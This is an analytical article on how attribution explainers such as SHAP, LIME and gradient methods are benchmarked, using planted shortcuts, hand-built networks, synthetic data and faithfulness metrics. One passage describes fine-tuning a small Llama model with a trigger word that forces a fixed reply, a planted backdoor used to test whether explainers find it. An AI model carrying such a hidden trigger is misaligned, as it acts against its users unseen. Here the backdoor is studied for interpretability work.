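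The explainers did much worse on the blurred background, scoring 0.13 to 0.35 for models that relied on it. The size of this drop is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

The researchers imitated a user who doesn't know about the signal by comparing heatmaps from spurious and normal models on images without it. For the tag, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for every explainer except guided backpropagation, where it was at least 0.64. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explainers do not reveal an unknown signal. But they regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. This difference may not help a user, because two normal models trained from different starting weights may also produce different heatmaps.

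Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity scores are too hard to interpret. In one test, random heatmaps scored 0.965 against the correct mask. As an alternative to these scores, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple shapes, then trained a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

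Given heatmaps from new models, the classifier was right about 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the planted signal. Even on images without the signal, it was right 84% to 90% of the time if the image belonged to the planted class, and 59% to 69% if it didn't. Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that is not visible in the image, though Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see that information. Their classifier had also learned from 70 models with the same shortcut, which a user can't do when the shortcut is unknown.

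In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also warned some of 200 participants about possible spurious signals, then asked all of them to rate models. Without a warning, the median rating of a spurious model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median with SmoothGrad was still 3 among participants who had been warned. Only warned participants who saw results from TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names, gave a median rating of 2.

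Anyone who already suspects that a model relies on a feature can test this without a heatmap by adding the feature to images, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their models. Explainers would be most valuable for finding shortcuts nobody has thought to test, but these experiments give little reason to rely on them for that.

### From planted features to natural evidence

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a tension between making a planted feature easy enough for the model to adopt and keeping the dataset natural. Coin-toss labels give the strongest guarantee that the model uses the feature, but they make the task the least natural. Keeping more of the original labels makes the task more realistic but weakens the guarantee.

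Planted features are therefore usually simple and dominant, which makes them easier to find than most natural evidence. Suppose an explainer's scores contain random errors of about 1 in either direction. If a planted token contributes 10 to the output, it will almost always rank first. If the same total comes from 50 words that contribute 0.2 each, the errors will be much larger than the differences between those words and the rest. The explainer would look excellent in the first case and almost useless in the second, although its errors are the same size.

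Making a shortcut slightly more complex can make it harder for an attribution method to find. On long film reviews, Bastings and colleagues found that gradient × input always identified a single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut also needed a context token. Yang and Kim acknowledge that good results on BAM may not carry over to real images, but they expect an explainer that fails an easy test to fail harder ones too. That is a sensible default, but for BERT on SST-2, gradient × input did better on the token-in-context shortcut than on the single-token one.

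The networks in these experiments are also small by current standards. The ranking of the explainers changed between an LSTM and BERT, so we shouldn't assume it would hold for a large language model.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explainer before using it on a real model, by training a similar model that has to use a known feature and checking that the explainer highlights that feature. This makes sense if the planted feature resembles the one the user is worried about. An explainer that finds a planted hospital tag will probably find other tags in similar models, but it could easily miss a faint change in texture across a whole lung.

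## Tests on models whose computation is known

Planting a feature can guarantee that a model uses it, but the model may use other features too. Researchers can remove most of this uncertainty by writing the model's function by hand, or by training a model on inputs made of removable parts and measuring how the output changes when a part is missing. Both approaches give a reference that describes the model, but researchers still have to turn the model's behaviour into one number per feature, and they can do this in more than one reasonable way.

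### Functions written by hand

A common test checks whether an explanation leads to the same decision as the model. Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, objects that two explanations can pass this test while giving different reasons. The paper instead proposes generating transparent classifiers, so the researcher knows the reason for every decision in advance.

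Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, including Guidotti, describe these classifiers as systems of rules. For example, a made-up rule might approve a loan if the applicant earns more than $30,000 and owes less than $5,000. For an applicant who meets both conditions, the reference explanation is income and debt, and any credit given to the postcode is an error. Nobody trains the classifier, so it can't have learned a shortcut. However, the method can only test explainers that work from inputs and outputs alone, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP.

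*OpenXAI* uses the weights of a trained logistic regression, a model simple enough to read, as the reference. These weights are the same for every input, whereas most attributions depend on the input. Suppose two features have weights of 2 and 1 and averages of zero. At (0.1, 1), their interventional Shapley values are 0.2 and 1, so SHAP ranks the second feature above the first, which reverses the reference ranking. Plain gradients are proportional to the weights, so they match the reference ranking on every input. SHAP can still be right about why the prediction differs from the average.

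*OpenXAI* also includes a synthetic data generator. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) criticise it in *XAI-Units* because its reference attributions hold only for the most accurate possible model, and a trained model may be less accurate. Their own benchmark pairs each synthetic table with a small neural network whose weights they set by hand.

### Unit tests for single behaviours

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of software at a time. XAI-Units applies the idea to explainers, with a separate network for each behaviour. Three of the behaviours are likely to cause trouble:

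- **Interaction:** a category changes the weight of a number, as when salary counts for more in an older applicant's credit score.
- **Cancellation:** one feature wipes out the effect of another. A normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
- **Discontinuity:** the gradient jumps at some point, although the output barely changes there.

The table also includes a plain weighted sum. The first three columns give the mean squared error against the reference. XAI-Units has no reference for discontinuity, so the last column measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Lower is better in every column.

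| Explainer | Weighted sum | Interaction | Cancellation | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 1.896 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 1.896 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 1.896 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.825 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 1.972 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 2.089 |

The gradient-based explainers failed the cancellation test because the gradient is zero when one feature cancels another, so neither feature gets credit. Suppose a feature would add 3 to the output, but a second feature cancels it. The reference removes the canceller first, which gives the canceller −3 and the other feature 3. Averaging over both removal orders gives exact Shapley values of −1.5 and 1.5.

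An exact Shapley explainer would therefore also have errors here, half as large as those of the gradient-based explainers, so its squared errors would be a quarter as large. If full cancellation accounts for all of the 0.175, an exact Shapley explainer would score about 0.044. Shapley sampling scored 0.055, so most of its error probably comes from the order that Lee and colleagues chose for the reference.

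The interaction test has the same problem. Suppose a model multiplies salary by 1 for young applicants and by 3 for old ones, and the baseline is a young applicant with a salary of 0. An old applicant with a salary of 1 gets an output of 3. The reference removes salary first, so it assigns 3 to salary and 0 to age. The exact Shapley values are 2 for salary and 1 for age.

Too few samples would explain Kernel SHAP's errors. Its regression returns exact Shapley values for any model if it includes every subset, so with enough samples and the same baseline it should match Shapley sampling. In the cancellation test, its error was more than eight times as large. Too few samples would also explain its perfect result on the weighted sum, where a small number of subsets is enough. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that explainers which fit a linear model struggle with networks that are far from linear,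 which may be true of LIME but doesn't explain Kernel SHAP's errors.

A unit that returns x − 100 if that is positive and 0 otherwise illustrates the discontinuity test. Between x = 99.99 and x = 100.01, the output rises by 0.01, but gradient × input jumps from 0 to about 100. Shapley sampling was the most stable explainer. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because an explainer that returned the same attribution for every input would get a perfect score.

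XAI-Units also found a software bug. One of its tests includes features that have no effect on the predicted class, and DeepLIFT gave them so much credit that its error averaged 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used library of explainers, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong layer of the network. Moving the step to the right layer reduced the error to zero. Finding such bugs may be the best use of hand-written models, because the right answer is not in dispute.

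### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) use trained networks and control the inputs instead. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings for cartoon birds, which makes 2,592 possible combinations. They chose 50 combinations at random as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, varying the viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

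Hesse and colleagues trained the networks on incomplete birds as well as whole ones, to avoid the artefacts that a grey patch over a lesion can cause. They removed between zero and five parts at random from half the training images. An incomplete bird may fit several species, and the network learns to treat them all as equally likely. The training images therefore already include beakless birds when the researchers later remove a beak to test the network.

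The reference importance of a part is the drop in the network's score for the species when that part is missing. Hesse and colleagues rank the five parts once by this drop and once by the attribution each receives, then calculate Spearman's correlation coefficient between the two rankings. They rescale the coefficient to run from 0 to 1 and call the result correctness, so a correctness of 0.5 means no correlation.

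They also measure completeness, which depends only on which parts an explanation marks as important. It combines four checks:

- The marked parts alone lead to the same prediction.
- Removing the marked parts changes the prediction.
- The marked parts cover a set that is enough to identify the species.
- The explanation leaves out parts and background objects that have little effect when removed.

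The table gives correctness and then completeness for two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.59 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.91 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.56 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
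| LIME | – / 0.91 | – / 0.86 | – / 0.90 |

Most of these explainers were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. The best correctness score, 0.79, is about what an explainer would get by ranking the top two parts correctly and the other three in reverse order. That would be good enough for many purposes, while a score of 0.51 is close to random.

LIME has no correctness score because Hesse and colleagues used it only to mark pixels as important or unimportant. They count missing scores as zero in the overall average, so LIME averages about 0.3 despite its high completeness. They did not test SHAP.

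### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this approach to three other kinds of data. For binary images, they reduce the birds to white silhouettes on black. Some species differ only in colour, so the number falls from 50 to 47. For time series, they trace each silhouette and record the distance from its centre to each successive point on the outline, which gives up to 1,251 values. To remove a wing from a series, they remove it from the image and trace the outline again.

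The tabular data have three features, each with 101 levels from 0 to 1. The label is positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The reference importance of a feature is the drop in the trained network's output when the feature goes down by one level, or 0.01.

The main score, similarity, compares two lists of importances that each add up to 1. It sums the smaller of the two values for each feature, so identical lists score 1 and lists with no overlap score 0.

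| Explainer | Binary images | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, two versions | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

T-SHAP is a variant of SHAP for time series, and LORE explains predictions with rules, which the researchers converted into attributions. The models' F1 scores were 0.89 on images, 0.63 on time series and 0.98 on tables. The low score on time series doesn't invalidate the reference, because the reference describes what the model does, including its mistakes.

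On the images, the ranking of the methods depends on the metric. LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest AUC, at 0.932, followed by Kernel SHAP at 0.848. The other four methods have AUCs between 0.500 and 0.573. LIME and Kernel SHAP divide the image into patches of similar pixels, which separates the bird from the background. But in a silhouette, nothing marks the edge of a wing where it overlaps the body, so the patches may not match the bird's parts.

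Kernel SHAP also had only 25 samples per image, while LIME had 1,500. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 to explain a single handwritten digit. If a silhouette has more than about 25 patches, 25 samples can't determine an attribution for each one. More samples might not raise the similarity much, though, because LIME had 60 times as many and scored lower. (The paper gives the standard deviation of Kernel SHAP's similarity as 1.210, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. The same number appears as the spread of another metric, so it is probably a copying error.)

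Kernel SHAP's score of 0.007 on time series is low enough to suggest a problem with the settings. Spreading the attribution evenly over the series would almost certainly score much higher. If the reference attribution were spread evenly across 1,251 time steps, a score of 0.007 would mean that Kernel SHAP had put all its attribution on about nine of them. Its AUC of 0.500 fits this interpretation, since an explainer that gives nearly every time step zero can't rank them.

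Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP scored 0.007 because it treated each time step as a separate feature and because it filled in absent values from a small set of class averages. T-SHAP used the same kind of averages and scored about 0.4, so the averages are unlikely to be the main cause. T-SHAP groups neighbouring time steps, which leaves far fewer features to estimate. Kernel SHAP had 1,251 separate features and needs at least that many model evaluations to determine all their attributions, unless it assumes that most are zero. Its score is therefore poor evidence about Shapley values for time series in general.

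### Why plain gradients scored 0.98

Plain gradients scored almost perfectly on the tabular data, mainly because the reference is nearly a gradient itself. When a feature changes by 0.01, the output changes by about 0.01 times the gradient, and the factor of 0.01 disappears when the importances are rescaled to add up to 1. Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline of zero, a much larger change than 0.01.

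A small function shows how much this matters. Let f = min(x₁, 0.5) + 0.25x₂, and explain its output at (1, 1).

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output after one step of 0.01 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| As a share of the total | 0 | 1 |
| Exact Shapley value, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| As a share of the total | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The function is flat in x₁ above 0.5, so a small decrease in x₁ has no effect, even though x₁ supplies most of the output. The similarity between the two sets of shares is min(0, 2/3) + min(1, 1/3) = 1/3. Both sets of shares are calculated correctly, but an exact Shapley explainer would score 0.33 on this input and plain gradients would score 1.

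The same thing can happen in the benchmark's own task. At (1, 0.2, 0.2), the weighted sum is 0.616, just above the threshold of 0.6. Setting any feature to zero takes the sum below the threshold, so the Shapley values are about a third each for a network that has learned the rule well. But the sine curve is almost flat near x₁ = 1, so the one-step reference gives about 1% of the importance to x₁, 66% to x₂ and 33% to x₃. An exact Shapley explainer would have a similarity of about 0.67 to this reference.

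The scores in the table fit this account. Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients work very differently, but all three use a zero baseline and scored between 0.60 and 0.64. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason for Kernel SHAP's score, because three features have only six subsets besides the empty and full sets, and 25 samples should cover most of them.

The reference used by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in effect takes the input one level lower as its baseline, although they count needing no baseline as one of its advantages. If each feature had only two levels, 0 and 1, lowering a feature one step from (1, 1) would set it to 0, and the reference shares for f would be 2/3 and 1/3, the same as the Shapley values. The one-step reference is right for someone who wants to know what a slightly lower income would do to a credit score, but it can be badly misleading for someone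 who wants to know how much of the score is due to income.

### When either of two features is enough

Removing one feature at a time also gives odd scores when features are redundant, as with the model that needed only the animal or its background. For example, a classifier might return 1 for any review that contains "superb" or "excellent". If a review contains both, removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, so each word scores zero, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5.

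Single removal distinguishes this classifier from one that requires both words, but Shapley values do not. If both words were required, each would still have a Shapley value of 0.5, while single removal would give each a score of 1. Shapley values are therefore not simply the better reference.

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) had to choose between these conventions in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, where they built an image network by hand. The network recognizes small patterns and combines them with logical operations such as "and" and "or". They derive the reference by tracing influence back from the output, dividing it among the active inputs at an "or" and passing the full amount to every input at an "and".

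| Reference | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Brandt and colleagues' rule | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |

Brandt and colleagues' rule separates the two cases without giving redundant words zero, but its attributions don't always add up to the output, so an explainer with local accuracy can't reproduce the rule exactly. Although they knew every weight in the network, they also left some cases out of their test sets because the right attribution was ambiguous. One example is a class defined by the absence of a pattern that can take either of two forms.

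Redundancy is probably common in FunnyBirds. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible part combinations are species, so a bird that has lost one part can usually be only one species. Even without its tail, the part with the most variants, a bird fits a second species in only about 14% of cases. An ideal classifier would therefore lose little confidence when any one part is missing, and small quirks of the network could determine how the parts rank. This may partly explain why correctness scores were modest for every explainer. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the explainers may be bad at conveying relative importance, or that one number per part may be too simple a description of the network.

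The completeness score handles redundancy better, because an explanation can match any set of parts that identifies the species. But one of its four checks still removes parts one at a time. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network, removing one has little effect, so an explanation that marks both loses points for including unimportant parts.

### A reference from the data generator

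*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) describes another tabular benchmark with a separate reference for each input. It has three tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. Only five or six features affect the label, and the rest are noise. In the linear task, each class's score is a weighted sum of five features, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding random noise. The other two tasks use curved functions and products of features.

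Katakam also proposes AGOP-IxG, the explainer that gives the paper its name. It is a form of gradient × input that first filters the gradient, keeping the directions in which the network's gradients are strong across the training data and discarding the weak ones. The table gives each explainer's average rank correlation with the reference, followed by the share of its attribution that fell on noise features. SHAP here means the Deep SHAP software.

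| Explainer | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.526 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.536 |

AGOP-IxG ranks first on both measures in all three tasks. But the reference comes from the function that generated the labels, not from the trained network, which may use different features from that function. Katakam excludes misclassified inputs for this reason, but the network may also have used different features on inputs it classified correctly.

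In the two nonlinear tasks, the network classified 100% of the training data correctly but only about 85% of the test data. Katakam attributes the gap to noise in the labels. If so, the network must have departed from the reference function to fit the noisy training labels, and it may have used the noise features to do so. Some of the attribution that SHAP gave to those features could then be correct, and AGOP-IxG's filter could be hiding a real dependence. Changing the noise features and rerunning the network would show how much it relies on them.

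The nonlinear references also use gradient × input, applied to the generating function. One of the class scores is sin(x₀) + x₁². At (1, 1), with averages of zero, the reference gives x₁ 79% of the credit, while Shapley values with the averages as a baseline give it 54%. This is another way SHAP could lose points without making a mistake. It doesn't guarantee gradient-based explainers a high score, though, since ordinary gradient × input did worse than SHAP on all three tasks.

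AGOP-IxG had no such lead on two real datasets. For each explainer, Katakam removed the features it ranked highest overall, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. The five explainers were nearly tied, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset. Katakam points out that this test evaluates an average ranking of the features, not individual explanations.

### From small models to large ones

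Hand-written networks can exaggerate an explainer's weaknesses. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the XAI-Units data. In the cancellation test, the error of the gradient-based explainers fell from 0.175 on the hand-written network to between 0.060 and 0.108 on the trained one, even though the two networks compute similar functions. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients are zero.

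XAI-Units includes one test on a language model, a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it to give a fixed one-token reply whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions, and the more heavily tuned one responded to the trigger more reliably but lost much of its ability on other tasks. The scores below are higher when more of the attribution falls on the trigger.

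| Explainer | Heavily tuned model | Lightly tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The explainers rank in the same order on both models, which gives some support for using simple models to choose an explainer. Their scores, however, did not carry over. Occlusion fell from a perfect score to 0.078 on a model that had the same size and trigger word but kept more of its ordinary abilities. If results change this much between two versions of a small model, a high score on a hand-written network is weak evidence of how well an explainer will work on a model hundreds of times larger.

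Failures are more informative than passes if the reference matches what the explainer is meant to calculate. An explainer that can't recover its own target on a function of three features is unlikely to do so on a language model. The cause may be a bug or a setting that the user can fix. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their bird images alongside tests on natural images, since the bird images lack much of the variety of real photographs.

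Large models are easier to measure by intervention than to write by hand, because intervention only requires changing inputs and running the model again, but a long input can be changed in too many ways to test them all. The five parts of a cartoon bird have only 32 subsets, so researchers could test every subset and calculate exact Shapley values as a second reference. A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words, before counting larger subsets, and removing words one at a time would miss any pair in which either word is enough to produce the output.

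## Do the different tests rank explainers alike?

Many measures of faithfulness use no reference. They change the input according to an explainer's attributions, rerun the model and record how the output changes. The explainer that scores best on one of these measures often does not score best on another, or when scored against a reference.

### Scoring an explainer by changing the input

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are common measures for text. DeYoung and colleagues define them for a rationale r, the words an explainer picks out, where f is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted:

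comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the rationale's words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words are kept. A good rationale therefore has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose the film review's probability of 0.91 falls to 0.40 without "acting is superb" and to 0.88 with only those three words. The rationale then has a comprehensiveness of 0.51 and a sufficiency of 0.03.

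For explainers that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues apply both formulas to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. The table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for the same classifiers and explainers that they compared with human annotations.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
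| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

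LIME does best on both measures for six of the seven datasets. Attention agrees best with the annotators on five datasets but has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three explainers on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful. But LIME may have had an advantage because, like both measures, it works by removing words.

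The two measures also rank explainers differently. Gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness for every dataset, but attention scores better on sufficiency for five of them. The sufficiency margins are only 0.009 to 0.015, so this is weak evidence about the two explainers, but it shows that the choice of measure can determine which one ranks higher.

For images, the equivalent measures are deletion and insertion. Deletion blanks out pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the model's score for the original class. If the explainer is good, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

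All these measures depend only on how an explainer ranks the features. Infidelity also uses the size of the attributions. It subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and compares the change that the attributions φ predict with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of [ Σ φᵢIᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Sensitivity-N is similar to infidelity. It replaces N randomly chosen pixels, repeats this many times, and correlates the total attribution of the replaced pixels with the change in output. Doubling every attribution would leave this correlation unchanged but usually change the infidelity.

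### Inputs unlike the training data

A grey patch over a lesion or blacked-out pixels can change the model's output just because the training images contained nothing like them.

Hooker and colleagues introduced one response in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with blacked-out pixels, the unfamiliarity of those pixels should no longer reduce its accuracy.

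Retraining takes a lot of compute, because each explainer needs a new network for every fraction of pixels removed. Another problem is that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If an explainer outlines each bird precisely, the network can learn to recognise the species from the shape of the removed region.

ROAR also tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a hospital tag, although the lesion is equally good evidence. A perfect explainer highlights the tag. When ROAR removes the tag and retrains, the new network learns to use the lesion and accuracy barely falls, so the perfect explainer gets a poor score.

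Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, studied the problem using networks whose weights they set by hand, so that they would know in advance which pixels mattered. To show that designing the data alone would not guarantee this, they trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When they tested the objects separately, it classified the edge objects correctly every time but did no better than chance on the central ones.

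In their main task, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. The first layers detect each colour exactly. They use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number x, the expression

ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if not. Subtracting the version for i = 127 from the version for i = 126 gives a detector that responds only to 127. The network combines three such detectors, for red, green and blue, by adding their outputs, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU again. A pixel that matches on all three gets 1, and a pixel that matches on only two gets 0. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and a softmax function converts the counts into probabilities.

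The reference mask gives +1 to pixels of the winning colour, −1 to pixels of the other three colours and 0 to the background. These values are a choice, even when every weight is known. Suppose three colours have 10, 9 and 5 pixels. Removing one pixel of the 9-pixel colour raises the winner's probability by 0.148, but removing one of the 5-pixel colour raises it by only 0.002. The mask gives both pixels equal importance because each changes its own colour's count by one.

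Zhang and colleagues then imitated a trained network's reaction to unfamiliar inputs by adding channels that switch on for any colour other than the background and target colours. They connected these channels to the counting layers at random, so a black pixel changes the counts unpredictably, although it looks almost the same as the dark grey background.

The choice of settings had a large effect on some explainers. An explainer passed if its F1 score against the mask was at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour. Occlusion was just as sensitive. LIME failed with one program for dividing the image into patches and passed with two others.

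Deep SHAP, which Zhang and colleagues call DeepSHAP, located the coloured pixels well but often gave them the wrong sign. It also used the black baseline, and they don't report results with the correct one, so the baseline may have caused the sign errors.

To test the measures, they ranked eight explainers by F1 score, then separately by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, each of which replaced pixels with black. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each measure's ranking and the F1 ranking. The last two columns give the correlations recalculated from the ranks in the paper's appendix, and these do not match the reported values.

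| Measure | Reported, with reaction to unseen colours | Reported, without it | Recalculated, with it | Recalculated, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make these measures unreliable. Both sets of figures fit this conclusion, but the comparison is seriously flawed because, according to the captions, the F1 ranking uses only the winning colour's pixels in the first setting and all coloured pixels in the second. Deletion ranks the eight explainers identically in both settings, so the change in its correlation with the F1 ranking must come from the F1 ranking.

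The appendix also says that the second network keeps the channels that react to unseen colours, which contradicts the appendix's own heading. Insertion ranked DeepSHAP last in the first setting and first in the second, so something about the network did affect that measure. But with only eight explainers, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.5 or more about one time in ten, so none of these values is precise. The experiment shows how a black patch can distort a measure's results, but not how much of the disagreement this causes.

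The rankings agreed much more closely on a second task. The network counts white pixels and returns the remainder after dividing the count by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. The correlations with the F1 ranking were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the measures. They changed one pixel at a time and counted how often the output changed, which happens only when the pixel is white. The white pixels are also the reference mask, so the adapted measures were nearly another way of scoring against the mask.

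### Rankings across models and datasets

Different explainers can give users conflicting attributions, a problem studied in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). A published ranking of explainers can tell users which to trust only if it holds for models and datasets other than those used to produce it.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested this with eight explainers, six image networks and four datasets. They removed pixels in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant. If the explainer is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. The study covered 26 test cases, and not every network was paired with every dataset.

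They called two rankings strongly correlated if Spearman's coefficient was above 0.8.

| What changed between the two rankings | Strongly correlated pairs |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

For example, guided backpropagation did very well on one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but came third from last on the same type of network trained on pictures of food. Rankings changed much less during training. For one network, the ranking after 100 rounds was almost the same as after 200.

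Different networks may need different explainers, so the first two rows don't necessarily count against the measure. Bastings and colleagues also found, using planted tokens, that the best explainer for an LSTM could be among the worst for BERT. The last row is more troubling, because its two rankings use the same network, images and attributions and differ only in the scoring.

Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, a method that fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. Its developers had reported that this made the two orders of removal agree, but on the four test cases Duan and colleagues selected, no pair of rankings was strongly correlated.

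The study's solution, Meta-Rank, combines all 26 rankings. For each pair of explainers, it calculates how often one ranks above the other, converts this into log odds, and finds a score for each explainer that fits these comparisons. Gradient × input came first with a score of 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution, an early gradient-based method, came last with −3.97. The study didn't include SHAP.

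If the logarithms are natural, the gap between the top two means that gradient × input would win only about 56% of the time, or 14 or 15 of the 26 cases. An average over many networks also poorly predicts the ranking for any one of them when the rankings vary so much. Duan and colleagues hope that using more diverse cases will help cancel the bias from removing pixels, but averaging can't cancel a bias that favours the same explainer every time.

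### Two correct attributions and six scores

Measures can disagree even when nothing is wrong with the model, the explainers or the altered inputs. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb", "never" and "dull". A model adds 2 points for "superb" and 3 points if "never" and "dull" are both present, but adds nothing for "never" or "dull" alone, so the review scores 5.

The Shapley values are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, gives 2, 3 and 3. Each explainer has calculated what it is meant to. The table shows the scores for both, with the better result in bold.

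| Measure | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of the top word (lower is better) | **3** | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top word (higher is better) | 2 | **3** |
| Sufficiency of the top two words | 3 | **2** |
| Comprehensiveness of the top two words | **5** | 3 |
| Infidelity, removing one word at a time (lower is better) | 1.5 | **0** |
| Infidelity, removing all three words together | **0** | 9 |

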